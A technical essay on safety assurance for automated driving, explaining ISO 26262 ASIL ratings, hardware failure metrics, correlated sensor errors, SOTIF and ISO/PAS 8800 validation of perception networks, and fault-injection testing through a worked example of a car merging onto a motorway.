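Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They deliberately ignore causes in the hazard analysis, which greatly reduces the number of situations to analyse. They leave out rain, for example, because it makes a late reaction more likely but, by their account, does not change the consequences.

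The merging car's hazard is therefore "merges into a gap that is too short for the traffic behind", and its rating is the same whether the cause is a broken lidar, a camera error caused by a narrow car or a false radio message.

### Rating the merge

ISO 26262 rates each hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales. *Severity* ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, describes how often the vehicle is in the situation. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, describes how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings determine the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which ranges from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

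Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut for the standard's official table. If none of the three ratings (severity, exposure and controllability) is zero, their sum gives the level. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Any lower sum is "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering is enough.

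If the merging car joins at 20 m/s in front of traffic moving at 30 m/s, severity is S3, because a collision could throw either vehicle into a barrier or another lane, and the vehicle behind might be a motorcycle.

A commuter who merges 400 times a year and has another vehicle close enough to matter one time in ten faces this situation 40 times a year. The standard's frequency scale puts situations that arise at least once a month in E3 and those that arise on almost every drive in E4, so the exposure rating is E3.

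Controllability is harder to rate because the driver behind can also prevent the crash. With the real gap of 36 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 21 metres left and needs to brake at about 2.4 m/s², which most drivers could manage. But the hazard covers every gap that is too short, and with a gap of 15 metres the cars would collide before the driver had reacted. ISO 26262 requires the most demanding rating found for each hazard, so the merge gets C3. The severity, exposure and controllability ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

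The table shows how much depends on the analyst's choices when severity is S3.

| Exposure | C1: easy to control | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2: a few times a year | QM | A | B |
| E3: once a month or more | A | B | **C** |
| E4: almost every drive | B | C | D |

If an attentive driver were supervising the merge and could look over a shoulder and refuse the gap, controllability might be rated C2, which would result in ASIL B. Without a driver, the C2 rating can't be justified this way. Becker and colleagues, who used the 2011 edition, found no clear guidance on rating controllability for automated vehicles. They chose C3 for the highest levels of automation because such a vehicle might not have a steering wheel. Four of their five hazards rose from ASIL B to ASIL D once they stopped assuming an engaged driver, and the fifth was already at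 D.

An ASIL is not a probability, and a rating of ASIL B does not mean that mediocre sensors are good enough. In a worked example by Werling and colleagues, a car encounters a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane about once in 50 hours of driving. If the car never reacted, one encounter in ten would be fatal, which is one fatal collision every 500 hours. To keep the risk to one fatal collision in a billion hours, the car can fail to react in at most five of every ten million encounters. The hazard is still rated only ASIL B, based on S3 for severity, E2 for exposure and C3 for controllability.

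The manufacturer can also remove the function. In another example, Werling and colleagues advised against offering automatic lane changes because the feature would have needed a failure rate that looked unrealistically low for the planned sensors. The maker of the merging car could leave merging to humans for the same reason.

### A goal with a deadline

The analysts then write a *safety goal* for each hazard, such as "the car shall not merge into a gap that is too short for the traffic behind", rated ASIL C. Engineers break the goal down into requirements for the sensors, the computer and the steering. Schildbach explains that each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves, so the rear distance measurement must also meet ASIL C.

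The goal also has a time limit, the *fault-tolerant time interval*, which is the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. Lindland (2023) says in *An Overview of ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 2)* that engineers divide this time among the functions that must detect the fault and complete the response.

Suppose the lidar's timing circuit fails just before the planner accepts a gap to merge into, and the car would cross the lane marking 1.2 seconds later. The engineers might allow 0.3 seconds to detect the fault, 0.1 to decide how to respond and 0.8 to steer back. Checking the lidar against the radar would be too slow if it took two seconds to confirm a disagreement, even if the check never made a mistake. Stopping from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes five seconds, so the car has to abandon the merge first and find somewhere to stop afterwards.

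Schildbach criticises ISO 26262 for tacitly assuming that a vehicle becomes safe when it detects a fault and switches the function off. Switching off is reasonable for cruise control with a driver present, but dangerous for a driverless car halfway onto a motorway.

### Three measures for hardware

Hardware parts fail at random, and engineers can estimate how often. They usually express the rate in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Werling and colleagues describe calculations that combine component failure rates, taken from databases and experience, with an analysis of how the parts are connected.

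The calculations depend on what happens after a fault. A *single-point fault* directly violates the safety goal in a part with no safety mechanism. A *residual fault* also violates the safety goal directly, but in a part whose safety mechanism does not cover that fault. A *latent fault* does no harm by itself and goes unnoticed, but it removes protection against another fault. A failed monitoring circuit is the usual example.

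*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of a part's dangerous failures, weighted by their rates, that a safety mechanism detects or controls. If a part has a dangerous failure rate of 500 FIT and coverage is 99%, the residual rate is 500 × (1 − 0.99) = 5 FIT.

Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, U the rate of single-point faults, R the rate of residual faults and L the rate of latent faults. The three measures are:

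- Single-point fault metric (SPFM) = 1 − (U + R) / λ
- Latent fault metric (LFM) = 1 − L / (λ − U − R)
- Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) ≈ U + R + ½ × M × L × T

In the last formula, M is the rate of dangerous failures that the safety mechanism would normally catch, and T is the vehicle's operating life. The product covers cases in which the safety mechanism has already failed unnoticed when the main part fails. It includes a factor of one half because, averaged over the vehicle's life, the mechanism has had only half of T in which to fail. The formula is simplified to one part and one monitor.

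| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The figures for ASIL B are recommendations, so Werling and colleagues consider it unnecessary to calculate random failure rates for their ASIL B example.

If the merging car's lidar electronics fail dangerously at 500 FIT and a monitoring circuit with 99% coverage fails at 100 FIT, the total failure rate is 600 FIT and the residual rate is 5 FIT, which gives an SPFM of 99.2%. If nothing checks the monitor, all of its failures are latent and the LFM is 83.2%, which is enough for level C but not for level D. Over a life of 10,000 hours, the PMHF is about 5.3 FIT. A self-test at every start that finds 90% of the monitor's failures raises the LFM to 98.3% but lowers the PMHF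 only to about 5.0 FIT. A manufacturer that reported only the PMHF could therefore leave the monitor untested with little effect on the reported figure.

These results depend heavily on the claimed coverage. Suppose 50 of the 500 FIT come from timing faults that lengthen every distance, and the monitor only checks whether data arrive. Coverage then cannot exceed 90%. The SPFM falls to 91.7%, which is too low for ASIL C, although the PMHF of about 50 FIT still meets the target. Measuring the known distance to a reflector inside the lidar's housing would expose a constant timing offset. An assessor should therefore ask for the coverage of each type of fault and supporting test results.

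The targets are also less strict than they look. A rate of 100 FIT is 10⁻⁷ per hour, numerically equal to the European Commission's indicative limit for deaths from all causes. Most dangerous hardware failures will not kill anyone, but a permanent, undetected offset will still be present when the car next merges into a gap where it matters. For the commuter with 40 such merges a year, that takes about nine days on average. Schildbach considers the standard's failure rates generally too high for public acceptance of automated vehicles, though he notes that finished products usually have far lower rates than the targets allow.

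### Two channels and one cause

If one sensor cannot meet the requirement, designers can add another. Suppose a lidar channel and a radar channel each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. With p for the failure probability of one channel and β for the shared fraction, the probability of a double failure is roughly

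((1 − β)p)² + βp = 0.0000000096 + 0.000002 ≈ 0.000002.

That is once in about 500,000 hours, or 200 times as often as before. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared causes. Making each channel twice as reliable would only halve the risk, and adding a third channel that is vulnerable to the same causes would hardly reduce it.

For shared causes to contribute no more than coincidence does, β would have to be about as small as p, or one failure in 10,000. Nobody is likely to see enough failures to measure a β that small. Werling and colleagues note that such dependency parameters are hard to estimate in general because failures are rare. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mostly from examining the design.

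The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) develops more general formulas for redundant systems that also cover undetected failures and the effect of testing all channels at the same time. Analysts who use these formulas still need to identify what the channels share, which is much in the case of a lidar and a radar on the same car.

| Shared cause | What could happen in the merging car | Partial remedy |
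|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage drop restarts both sensors during the merge | Separate supplies |
| Clock | Both sets of readings are 0.3 seconds old, so a car closing at 10 m/s is three metres nearer than reported | Independent time checks |
| Mounting | A parking knock bends the bumper that holds both sensors | Separate mounting points |
| Dirt | Slush covers both sensors | Cleaning, and sensors in different places |
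| Weather | Heavy spray weakens the lidar and, to a lesser extent, the radar | Lower speed, or no merging |
| Fusion software | Both sensors are right, but the program that combines them misplaces the car | A separate check that bypasses the program |

Using different kinds of sensors helps, but Werling and colleagues give an example in which two kinds may miss the same object. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background. The condition that caused a failure can also impair the fallback. If steering control fails on a slippery road and the car responds by braking, the same slippery surface lengthens the stopping distance.

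Independence is still worth pursuing because it saves a great deal of testing. In another example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the person. To allow for the small sample, they add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. But if 2% of a typical sensor's misses had a cause that also affected a second sensor, the risk would rise by about 4 × 10⁻⁵, to more than four times the calculated value.

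ISO 26262 gives manufacturers another reason to claim independence, because *ASIL decomposition* lets them split a requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. Lindland describes an automated vehicle with two complete paths from sensors to steering and brakes, in which an ASIL D requirement becomes two ASIL B requirements. These are written B(D) to show that some ASIL D obligations still apply. If one path fails, the other does not provide ASIL D by itself, so the car has to stop safely unless it has further backup.

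Werling and colleagues conclude that the rule does not permit this for sensor channels like theirs. Each channel must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and no camera, lidar or radar detects every object every time. They therefore developed each channel to the full original level despite the redundancy. Their reading is more convincing for perception because it follows from a condition in the standard. Lindland's scheme may still suit computers or brake controllers, where each path can meet the requirement alone when it has no fault.

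### Why software has no failure rate

All software faults are systematic, so a programming mistake shows up in every car that runs the program whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Software does not wear out with use, so it has no failure rate λ to put into the formulas.

A trained network has no random failure rate. Engineers can count how often the merging car's camera network misjudges distances in a set of images, but the result depends on how many narrow cars the set contains, so it does not give a number of failures per hour that applies on other roads. The chip that runs the network does have a random failure rate, and a manufacturer can truthfully report a very low PMHF for the chip even if the network misjudges the distance to every narrow car.

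Redundancy is also less effective for software. Schildbach cites research showing that independent teams writing the same program are likely to make the same mistakes. He adds that developers cannot test software as exhaustively as hardware, so the quality of the development process is the main safeguard.

ISO therefore devotes a separate part of the standard to specifying software safety requirements, designing the architecture, writing and checking individual units, and testing the integrated program. The required rigour depends on the ASIL. For the program that counts the three sensors' votes, which is rated ASIL B, Werling and colleagues describe automated analysis of the source code and tests that execute every line and every branch. They acknowledge that the belief that these measures make faults rare enough is based on experience, because no statistical method for validating software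 reliability is broadly accepted.

For the merging car, full test coverage would show that the software follows the rule "accept a gap of 1.5 seconds or more", but not that 1.5 seconds is a wise choice. Werling and colleagues say that many software faults come from poor specifications, not programming errors. Ward complains of a "tick box" mentality among some users of the standard, which sets out what developers must achieve but not necessarily how. A complete set of process documents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks unless an assessor also examines the requirements.

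According to Schildbach, a manufacturer can bypass the normal process for a component with a long record of use if its observed incident rate is low enough, for example below 10 FIT (one incident in 100 million hours) for ASIL C. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need about 27 years to accumulate that many hours, so driving software that changes every few weeks will not qualify.

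For trained networks, ISO/PAS 8800 shifts attention from the program code to the training data and development tools. Werling and colleagues describe training the camera, lidar and radar networks on independent datasets to reduce the chance that they fail together. They also note two gaps in ISO/PAS 8800: it does not vary its recommended methods by integrity level, and it assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been translated into a performance target for the network.

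### The third edition

ISO is revising ISO 26262, and the 2018 edition remains current. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on the draft hardware part of the third edition and on the part covering supporting processes, such as the qualification of software components. The hardware ballot runs for 12 weeks and should close in early January 2027. Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change.

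One problem for the revision is that the standard was developed around separate systems such as brakes and steering, but newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. Ward asks what the "item" under analysis is in such a car, and how its maker can show that one function doesn't interfere with another. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt the software requirements to machine learning, add guidance on training data and cover systems that must keep working after a fault.

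The draft hardware part exempts systems already in development when it is published, so cars designed under the 2018 edition will remain on the road for many years. It also still excludes nominal performance, so it does not cover a camera that misjudges a narrow city car.

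## Evidence on perception errors that occur without any fault

ISO 21448, the standard for systems that work as built, covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. These include performance insufficiencies, such as the camera's trouble with narrow cars, and insufficiencies of specification, which ISO 26262 assumes do not exist. The rule that accepts 1.5-second gaps would be an insufficiency of specification if it led to dangerous merges.

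In 2019 ISO published a forerunner of its standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. In 2020 NHTSA released a study that applied the forerunner, together with ISO 26262, to a generic highway system that keeps a vehicle in its lane and changes lanes. That study is now mostly of historical interest because the 2022 edition of the standard reworked the definitions, covered all levels of automation and added a clause on vehicles already in use. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

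### Low sun behind the other car

Suppose the merging car has a rear camera and a rear radar. It joins the motorway heading east on a clear evening, with the sun a few degrees above the horizon, directly behind the car approaching on the main road. Glare obscures that part of the image, and the camera software leaves the approaching car off its list of objects.

The low sun is the triggering condition. The performance insufficiency is the camera's limited ability to record very bright and very dark areas in one image. ISO calls the missing car an *output insufficiency*, and the hazardous behaviour is merging into too short a gap. If the car merges whenever the camera reports a clear road, the camera has a *single-point* insufficiency. If the radar also has to report a clear road, the insufficiency is *multiple-point*, because the unsafe merge happens only when the radar misses the other car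 too.

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Merging at noon | Merging during a partial eclipse, which nobody has tried but which would go well |
| Hazardous | Merging with low sun behind the other car, after a tester has reported it | The same merge before anyone had thought of it |

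The aim is to leave as few cases as possible in the bottom row. The developers may have tested the car with the sun ahead, because human drivers complain about that, and never considered the sun behind. Once an analyst or a test driver finds the problem, the developers reproduce it, measure how often the camera misses the other car and decide whether that rate is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system, restrict what it does or hand the merge to a human.

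The easiest remedy here is to restrict when the car merges. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, and avoid merging when the sun is within ten degrees of the line of sight to the rear. But this rule would also stop it from merging on cloudy evenings. To prevent this, the developers might add a small neural network that detects actual glare, and safety would then partly depend on that network.

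Developers can test a known hazardous scenario as often as they like. To estimate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, they have to drive or simulate a great deal and measure how often something unexpected goes wrong.

### Thirty million hours

An *acceptance criterion* is the level of risk considered tolerable, for example a maximum accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. A *validation target* is a test result that would support the claim that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length.

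If hazardous events occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an event-free run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the European Commission's indicative limit, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take a little over eight years to reach that total. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Hours driven on earlier software count only if someone can show that each new version is no worse.

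Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated the cost of such a test for perception software, which requires labelling the correct answer in each image. They took Germany's rate of one road death per 250 million kilometres, required the software to be at least ten times safer and allotted at most half of the permitted risk to perception. Even with only one image every ten metres, the most favourable case needed 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them by hand would have cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. Automatic labelling would reduce the cost but not the number of images.

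Counting events more common than deaths reduces the amount of data needed. Gottschalk and colleagues note that using injuries instead cuts it by a factor of about 100. If one dangerously short merge in 100 is fatal, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour corresponds to 10⁻⁵ such merges per hour. Showing that rate takes 300,000 hours without one, or 30 days for the same fleet, but the manufacturer then has to justify the assumption that one in 100 is fatal.

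The same arithmetic gives a validation target for low sun. The commuter from the previous section makes 40 merges a year with another vehicle close enough to matter. Suppose two of them happen with low sun behind that vehicle, in 400 hours of driving. If the manufacturer allots 1% of the 10⁻⁷ to this condition, and one bad merge in 100 is fatal, the car may miss the other vehicle with a probability of at most

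10⁻⁹ ÷ (2/400 × 1/100) = 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or once in 50,000 low-sun merges. By the rule of three, showing this takes 150,000 such merges without a miss. The sun is low enough for perhaps an hour on a clear evening, so a test-track team that managed 30 merges an hour would need 5,000 clear evenings.

### Splitting the claim between sensors

If the car merges only when both the camera and the radar report a clear road, a merge goes wrong only when both miss the other vehicle. If their misses are independent, each sensor may miss once in about 224 merges, because 1/224 squared is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵. Giving each sensor half of the permitted 5% doubt raises the constant from 3 to 3.7, so each needs about 825 merges without a miss. The team can record both sensors in the same runs, so testing takes 28 evenings instead of 5,000.

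The reduction grows as the target gets stricter. With two independent networks, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula gives a reduction by a factor of about 28,700 in their most favourable case.

Unfortunately, the misses can be correlated even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose one approaching vehicle in 20 is a motorcycle, and each sensor misses one motorcycle in 20 but only one car in 500. Overall, each sensor misses 0.44% of vehicles, or one in 227, which is just good enough. But both sensors miss the same vehicle with probability

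(0.05 × 0.05²) + (0.95 × 0.002²) ≈ 0.00013,

or once in about 7,800 merges, more than six times as often as the target allows. This happens although the misses are independent for motorcycles and independent for cars. The correlation coefficient is only about 0.025, which an engineer could easily dismiss as negligible.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of nearly 0.6 between image-recognition networks, even when the networks had different training data and architectures. If two sensors each miss with probability p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At ρ = 0.6, the merging car would miss the other vehicle about once in 380 merges. Training the networks to make independent errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional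 digits worked better, though not well enough to achieve the full saving.

These were small academic image sets, and a radar and a camera differ more than two pictures of a digit do. It is fairly plausible that their errors are independent in low sun. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a radar that keeps its range measurements when direct sunlight blinds the camera. But the radar cannot fully replace the camera, since it may detect a vehicle 36 metres back without resolving which lane it is in. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover, not by the number of sensors. By that measure, a second rear camera adds almost no redundancy against low sun.

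Analysts can also account for correlation between sensor errors in the statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a binomial model, which assumes that sensor errors are independent, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence. The paper warns that it can be hard to say how confident to be in the whole system after combining separate tests of its channels.

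Successive images cause a similar problem. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 120 during a four-second merge and 99,000 over 825 merges. If the team treated every image as a separate test, the 3/n rule would give a miss rate of about one in 33,000 for the camera alone, even though the 825 merges support only one in 275. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after ten metres of driving. That distance seems too short for glare, which can last for the whole ramp and return at the same ramp the next evening. It is safer to count each merge once and to use many ramps.

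### How BMW's engineers combined the uncertainties

Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 suggests breaking the acceptance criterion down into performance targets for components but is vague about how. They propose building a statistical model of one dangerous scenario at a time, filling it with measurements and simulating it. Their main example, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, uses numbers chosen for illustration.

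The measure is the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, rather than whether the sensor passes or fails, because a car that brakes late may still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed.

Then they look for the factors that affect this distance. In one worked example, 100 test runs that change one factor at a time, starting from a low speed, show no effect from the angle of the stopped vehicle. Another 96 runs, covering all 16 combinations of four factors, show that the angle has a large effect at high speed. Dust on the merging car's camera lens could cause a similar problem. Dust and low sun may each be harmless alone but could together hide the other car, and testing them separately would miss this.

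The engineers put the factors into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from each factor to whatever it affects. They can estimate each element's probability distribution separately. A factor with several outgoing arrows accounts for correlated errors. Rain, for example, shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances, and a model that treated the two as unrelated could underestimate the risk. Low sun is less of a problem in this respect because the driver on the main road has the sun behind them and can see the merging car well enough to brake, although the road may still be wet from an earlier shower.

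Data from customers' cars show how often the scenario occurs and what form it takes, 1,000 test-track runs show how the sensors perform in it, and accident research gives the probability of injury at each impact speed. A computer then draws 100,000 artificial encounters from the model.

In the example, 5.6 in 100,000 encounters cause a severe or fatal injury. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. The example's rate for human drivers is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour across all scenarios, and the system's rate must be lower, a criterion known as a *positive risk balance*. The rate from this scenario alone is more than seven times that limit.

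The simulation also shows that the risk comes mainly from the car's own speed. The engineers reject a lower speed limit for the whole system because customers could then hardly use it. They also keep the delay in the sensor software, since it prevents false braking. The fleet data show that vehicles get stuck between lanes when the next lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it. This limit brings the risk within the allowance.

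An assessor should find this more useful than a large number of uneventful kilometres, because the analysis could fail, did fail and led to a specific change. However, the margin of ±1.08 on the figure of 5.6 is easy to misread, because it covers only the randomness of the simulation. Simulating a hundred times as many encounters would make the margin ten times smaller without adding any measurements of a real sensor. If the developers had forgotten about low sun, the model would omit it and the margin would look just as small.

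The variation that a sensor model leaves unexplained can also contain correlations. In one model, the chosen factors explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the detection distance, and the rest is treated as independent noise. If glare causes part of that noise in several sensors, they will fail together more often than the simulation predicts. Werling and colleagues model such correlations where they find them, for example between a camera's position and speed errors.

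Their estimates of rare failures are also less cautious than the 3/n rule. After n hours without a failure, they use 1/n, the average of the rates that remain plausible. For 2,000 hours this gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, while the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻³. An average is a reasonable input for a risk calculation, but a safety case should specify which figure it uses.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained networks

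A neural network that processes camera images may miss cars in front of a low sun simply because its training images contained few of them. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers such causes but leaves the hazard analysis to other standards. ISO acknowledges that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project. A manufacturer can follow all of it without showing that its system achieves any particular error rate.

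Its most practical addition is to treat the dataset as something that engineers specify, design, check and maintain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, emphasises that safety requirements for the network and requirements for the data need to be linked in both directions. For the merging car, the safety requirement might be to detect vehicles 60 metres back when the sun is within ten degrees of them. The data requirement would then call for enough images of this kind, taken at many ramps and including motorcycles. If someone later deletes the glare images because they look like bad photographs, engineers can use the link to see which safety requirement the data no longer supports.

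The test images must also be separate from the training images. It is better to assign whole drives to one set or the other than to split the images at random, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical and a random split could put one in each set. Werling and colleagues also recommend restricting developers' access to the test data so that it cannot influence the design even indirectly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares published driving datasets, including synthetic and cooperative ones, by the safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800 that they address.

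Another addition concerns performance measures and thresholds. Average accuracy can be almost meaningless for safety. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a module that checks at least five times a second whether the car is still inside its ODD. They require at least 99% correct answers and no more than one false answer in ten hours. At five answers a second, the module gives 180,000 answers in ten hours. The 99% requirement would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, so only the second requirement is of much use for safety.

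*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) bases its measure on the car's stopping distance, which was 25.55 metres on a dry road in its tests. A group of networks must reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of the object, and must stay confident while their disagreement shrinks. For the merging car, the corresponding distance would be at least the 45 metres that its gap rule requires. This measure is better than average accuracy, but it would not detect the error when the camera confidently places a narrow city car nine metres too far back, so a safety measure for merging must also include position error.

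ISO/PAS 8800 also covers what happens after sale, including collecting data from the road, evaluating new risks and retraining. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation. If the developers add glare images and retrain the camera network, they can't assume the result of the 825 merges still holds. But they can run the new network on the recorded images, as Werling and colleagues do with new software versions, as long as nobody has used those recordings for training.

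ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, not a full International Standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a planned series of International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements and leave details for methods such as machine learning to later parts. Both are at an early stage, so manufacturers will have to work with the 2024 specification for now.

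### Components rated as not safety-critical

Abbaspour and colleagues argue that engineers wrongly skip this analysis for AI components rated only QM under ISO 26262. In their example, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers to steer, and the driver accepts. They rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk at the same severity and controllability.

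A hazard rated QM (quality management), the lowest rating in ISO 26262, can still cause harm. The standard lowers a hazard's rating if the dangerous situation is rare. This makes sense for a broken circuit, which fails regardless of where the car is and so will seldom fail in that situation. But a triggering condition is part of the situation. If the software always mistakes a road parallel to a motorway for the motorway, the error occurs on every drive along that road. If 100,000 cars each made two such drives a year, the software would wrongly offer automated driving 200,000 times.

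However, Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the resulting risk in the example exceeds the acceptance criterion. One false answer in ten hours at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres, whereas the target they mention is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, the driver or another part of the car would have to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 errors, and they offer no evidence that this happens. They are also inconsistent about when the analysis is necessary, requiring it in some places if either severity or controllability is above zero and in another only if both are. Requiring both makes more sense, since an event that cannot injure anyone needs no injury analysis.

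ISO 21448 already covers these components, so the argument doesn't require a new framework. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping function whose moderate steering errors usually get a QM rating because an attentive driver can correct them. They still derive a maximum failure rate for it under ISO 21448, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and check it in road tests. By the 3/n rule, this check requires 3,000 hours without a failure, which is feasible.

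A full analysis of every AI component, as Abbaspour and colleagues demand, seems excessive. A short check of whether a wrong output could affect steering, braking or the decision to switch the system on would probably find most of the important cases. In the merging car, it would identify the small network that recognises glare. Developers might have given that network a QM rating when it only adjusted the camera's exposure, but once its output determines whether the car may merge, a failure to recognise glare can let the car merge in front of traffic its camera has not detected.

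## Evidence from injecting faults in simulation and on test tracks

Hazard analysis and statistical models predict what a car will do when a sensor is faulty. Engineers can check these predictions by *fault injection*, which means causing a sensor fault on purpose and recording what happens. The method is at least two decades old. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2004 paper on a test facility for fault management and a 2016 paper on injecting sensor faults into virtual tests.

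### Setting up the experiment

The experimenter chooses the fault, its size, where it enters the system, when it starts, how long it lasts and how the surrounding traffic behaves. For the merging car, the fault might be the lidar's nine-metre bias, starting five seconds before the merge and lasting until the end of the run. This bias can enter the system at several points.

| Entry point | What the engineers change | What the test bypasses |
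|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Add 60 nanoseconds to every lidar echo | Very little, but a simulator has to model the echoes |
| Object list | Report the other car at 45 metres instead of 36 | The perception software |
| Radio message | Alter the position that the other car reports | The other car's own equipment |

Falsifying the object list takes little effort and works in a simulator that doesn't model laser pulses. But a real timing fault would make the barrier and the road edge appear farther back, along with the other car, and the perception software might detect that the barrier had moved. A test that moves only the other car removes this clue, so it can make the merging car seem to handle the fault worse than it really would. The test can also make the merging car seem to handle the fault better, if the sudden jump in the raw data would have caused the software to lose track of the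 other car altogether.

The experimenter also has to run the same merge without the fault, because a bad merge can't be attributed to the fault if the car merges just as badly without it. The main measurements are how long the car takes to detect the fault, what it does in response and how the merge ends, for example how hard the driver behind has to brake. A car that detects the bias within 0.3 seconds still fails if it then stops abruptly on the ramp in front of a lorry.

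The result of a fault-injection test depends on the traffic as much as on the fault. Under the 1.5-second rule, the car accepts a gap measured at 45 metres or more, so a nine-metre bias changes its decision only when the other car is really between 36 and 45 metres back. If the other car is closer than that, the car still refuses the gap, and if it is farther away, the gap is long enough anyway. If a tester places the other car at random within 200 metres, only 4.5% of the runs can end in a bad merge. The rest end well even if the car has no protection against the bias.

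### Counting the faults that a car handles

The usual summary figure is *fault coverage*, the probability that the car handles a fault, given that one has occurred. If faults come in k types, then

C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

where wᵢ is the share of type i among the faults that occur in real use, and cᵢ is the probability that the car handles a fault of that type. Experimenters estimate cᵢ by injecting such faults and counting the successes. Diagnostic coverage, the figure in hardware analysis, has the same weighting but describes one safety mechanism, whereas here the whole car has to respond well.

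Suppose the merging car's lidar has only three types of fault.

| Fault | Share of real faults | Share that the car handles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of data | 70% | 100% |
| Frozen values | 20% | 95% |
| Bias | 10% | 20% |

The coverage is 0.70 + 0.19 + 0.02 = 0.91, or 91%. Testers who injected equal numbers of each fault type and counted successes would report 72%. Testers who unplugged the lidar in 98 of every 100 runs and injected each of the other two faults once would report 99%. All three figures describe the same car, so a coverage figure is nearly useless to an assessor who doesn't know the mix of faults it is based on.

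The individual probabilities are uncertain too. By the rule of three, a manufacturer needs about 300 injections of one type of fault without a miss to support 99% coverage of that type with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. The runs also have to vary as real faults and traffic do, because repeating one merge in a simulator with no random element produces the same result every time.

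Regulators also use "coverage" to mean how well a set of tests represents the situations the car will meet. A manufacturer that injected every relevant fault in every relevant situation would have complete test coverage, but its fault coverage would be very poor if the car mishandled half of those faults.

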